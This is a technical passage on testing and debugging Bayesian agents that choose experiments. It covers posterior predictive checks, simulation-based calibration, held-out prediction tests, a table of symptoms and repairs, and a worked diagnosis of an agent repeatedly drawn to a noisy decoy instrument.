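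A posterior predictive check tends to be lenient because it tests the model on the same data the agent used to fit it, as Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat explain in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems* (2026). The usual remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and predict the rest. For a single measurement $y$ with Gaussian noise, they draw noise $w$ with the same variance and use $y+w$ and $y-w$ as two measurements with independent errors. This requires a known noise variance, so it cannot resolve doubts about that variance. Posterior predictive checks also cannot detect model faults that would appear only in experiments the agent has not run.

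The agent may also have the right model but compute its posterior badly. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, tests the computation as follows:

1. Draw a setting of the unknowns from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the agent's inference method on the data and draw 19 samples from its posterior.
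3. Count how many of the samples lie below the true setting.
4. Repeat the process 400 times and plot how often each count occurs.

If the computation is correct, all 20 possible counts, from 0 to 19, are equally likely. Each should occur about 20 times, though by chance this could range from roughly 10 to 32. A U-shaped plot means the posterior is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope means it is biased. If a Gaussian posterior had half the correct standard deviation, the counts 0 and 19 would each occur about 75 times.

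An inference method that ignores the data and always returns the prior would pass this test. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to catch it by also ranking the likelihood of the data under each setting.

Errors in different parts of the prior can also cancel out. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the current posterior, simulates further data and updates again. This suits an agent that chooses experiments, because the agent does the same before every choice. None of these versions can show that the model is wrong about the world, since the model generates the test data.

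### Predict held-out experiments

The last test checks whether the agent's choices improve its predictions. Before the run, the designer sets aside experiments covering the situations that matter. The agent then chooses experiments until its budget runs out, while a second agent with the same model, inference method and options chooses at random. Over several runs, the designer compares the average log probability that each agent assigns to the held-out outcomes.

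The agent should not choose the held-out experiments, because they would then share its blind spots. The experiments also need to vary in kind, since further weighings on an offset scale, for example, would never expose the offset.

Ma and colleagues used independent predictions this way in their tests with missing mechanisms. Spreading experiments evenly gave a normalised squared error of 0.094, and choosing them where candidate models disagreed reduced it to 0.073. Their full system, which could also revise the models, reached 0.012, so revising the models helped more than choosing better experiments.

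Random choice can be a low standard. Akke and colleagues use a scale on which random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1. Language models beat the best statistical method on some datasets, but no configuration's average score reached 1.

A poor result on held-out experiments is not enough to identify the cause. There may be no fault if the designer wanted to learn one particular parameter and the held-out experiments test something else.

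### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the decoy more often as its variance rises | Reward includes noise, or the agent treats noise as drift | Reward changes in belief; learn the noise variance along with the drift |
| Agent picks the decoy more often as its outcomes become more varied, and more simulations reduce the effect | Biased EIG estimate from counting outcomes | Use more simulations, or subtract the score obtained with shuffled labels |
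| Agent avoids every noisy option, including informative ones | Penalty for noise | Remove or reduce the penalty |
| Reward levels off at a value that does not depend on the noise | New unknown for every reading, or a prior that resets | Average over those unknowns in the likelihood; carry the posterior forward |
| Reward fades slowly while beliefs swing back and forth | Two or more equally wrong hypotheses | Add hypotheses and test whether to reject the current class |
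| Realised gain is far above predicted gain | Noise variance too low, or a calibration error | Learn the variance; check the instrument against a known reference |
| Realised gain is far below predicted gain | Noise variance too high, or an inflated EIG estimate | Learn the variance; use more inner samples |
| Beliefs move more than uncertainty falls | Overreaction, a wrong likelihood, or error in measuring beliefs | Measure beliefs more precisely, then correct the likelihood or the update |
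| Simulation-based calibration gives a U shape | Approximate posterior too narrow | Improve the approximation, for example with a more varied ensemble |
| Held-out predictions are no better than with random choice | Missing mechanism, or information about the wrong quantity | Reserve some experiments for coverage; score information about what matters |

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an agent has ten instruments, each measuring a constant quantity. Nine have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth, a decoy, has noise with a standard deviation of 3. The agent assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 for all ten and estimates from the data how fast each quantity drifts. It always picks the instrument with the highest EIG.

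After an initial period, the agent picks the decoy in all 200 choices. When the designer lowers the decoy's standard deviation to 1, the agent picks it only about 20 times. At 1.5, the agent again picks it all 200 times, so the attraction depends on the decoy's variance.

The designer next makes the agent read the original decoy repeatedly. The reward levels off at about 1.4 nats per reading. A wrong fixed variance alone would not explain this, because the reward would still fade. The predicted and realised gains average 1.38 and 1.41 nats, so comparing them shows nothing unusual either. The agent predicts a large gain because it believes the quantity keeps changing.

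Changes in the agent's estimate are more revealing. The estimate jumps towards each new reading and then tends to jump back, so successive changes have a correlation of −0.47. If the model were right, the true correlation would be zero, and the correlation measured over 200 readings would rarely fall outside ±0.14.

A posterior predictive check confirms the problem. In data simulated from the fitted model, the 100th reading is typically about 37 units from the first, compared with about 4 units in the real data, so the quantity is not drifting as the model assumes. Simulation-based calibration does not detect this problem because the agent computes correctly with the wrong model.

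The designer can fix this by giving each instrument an unknown noise variance and estimating it together with the drift. If the designer knows the quantities are constant, it is simpler to remove drift from the model. The designer then repeats the tests. The decoy's estimated drift should shrink towards zero, its reward should fall about tenfold for each tenfold increase in readings, and the agent should pick it at most about 20 times in 200 choices.
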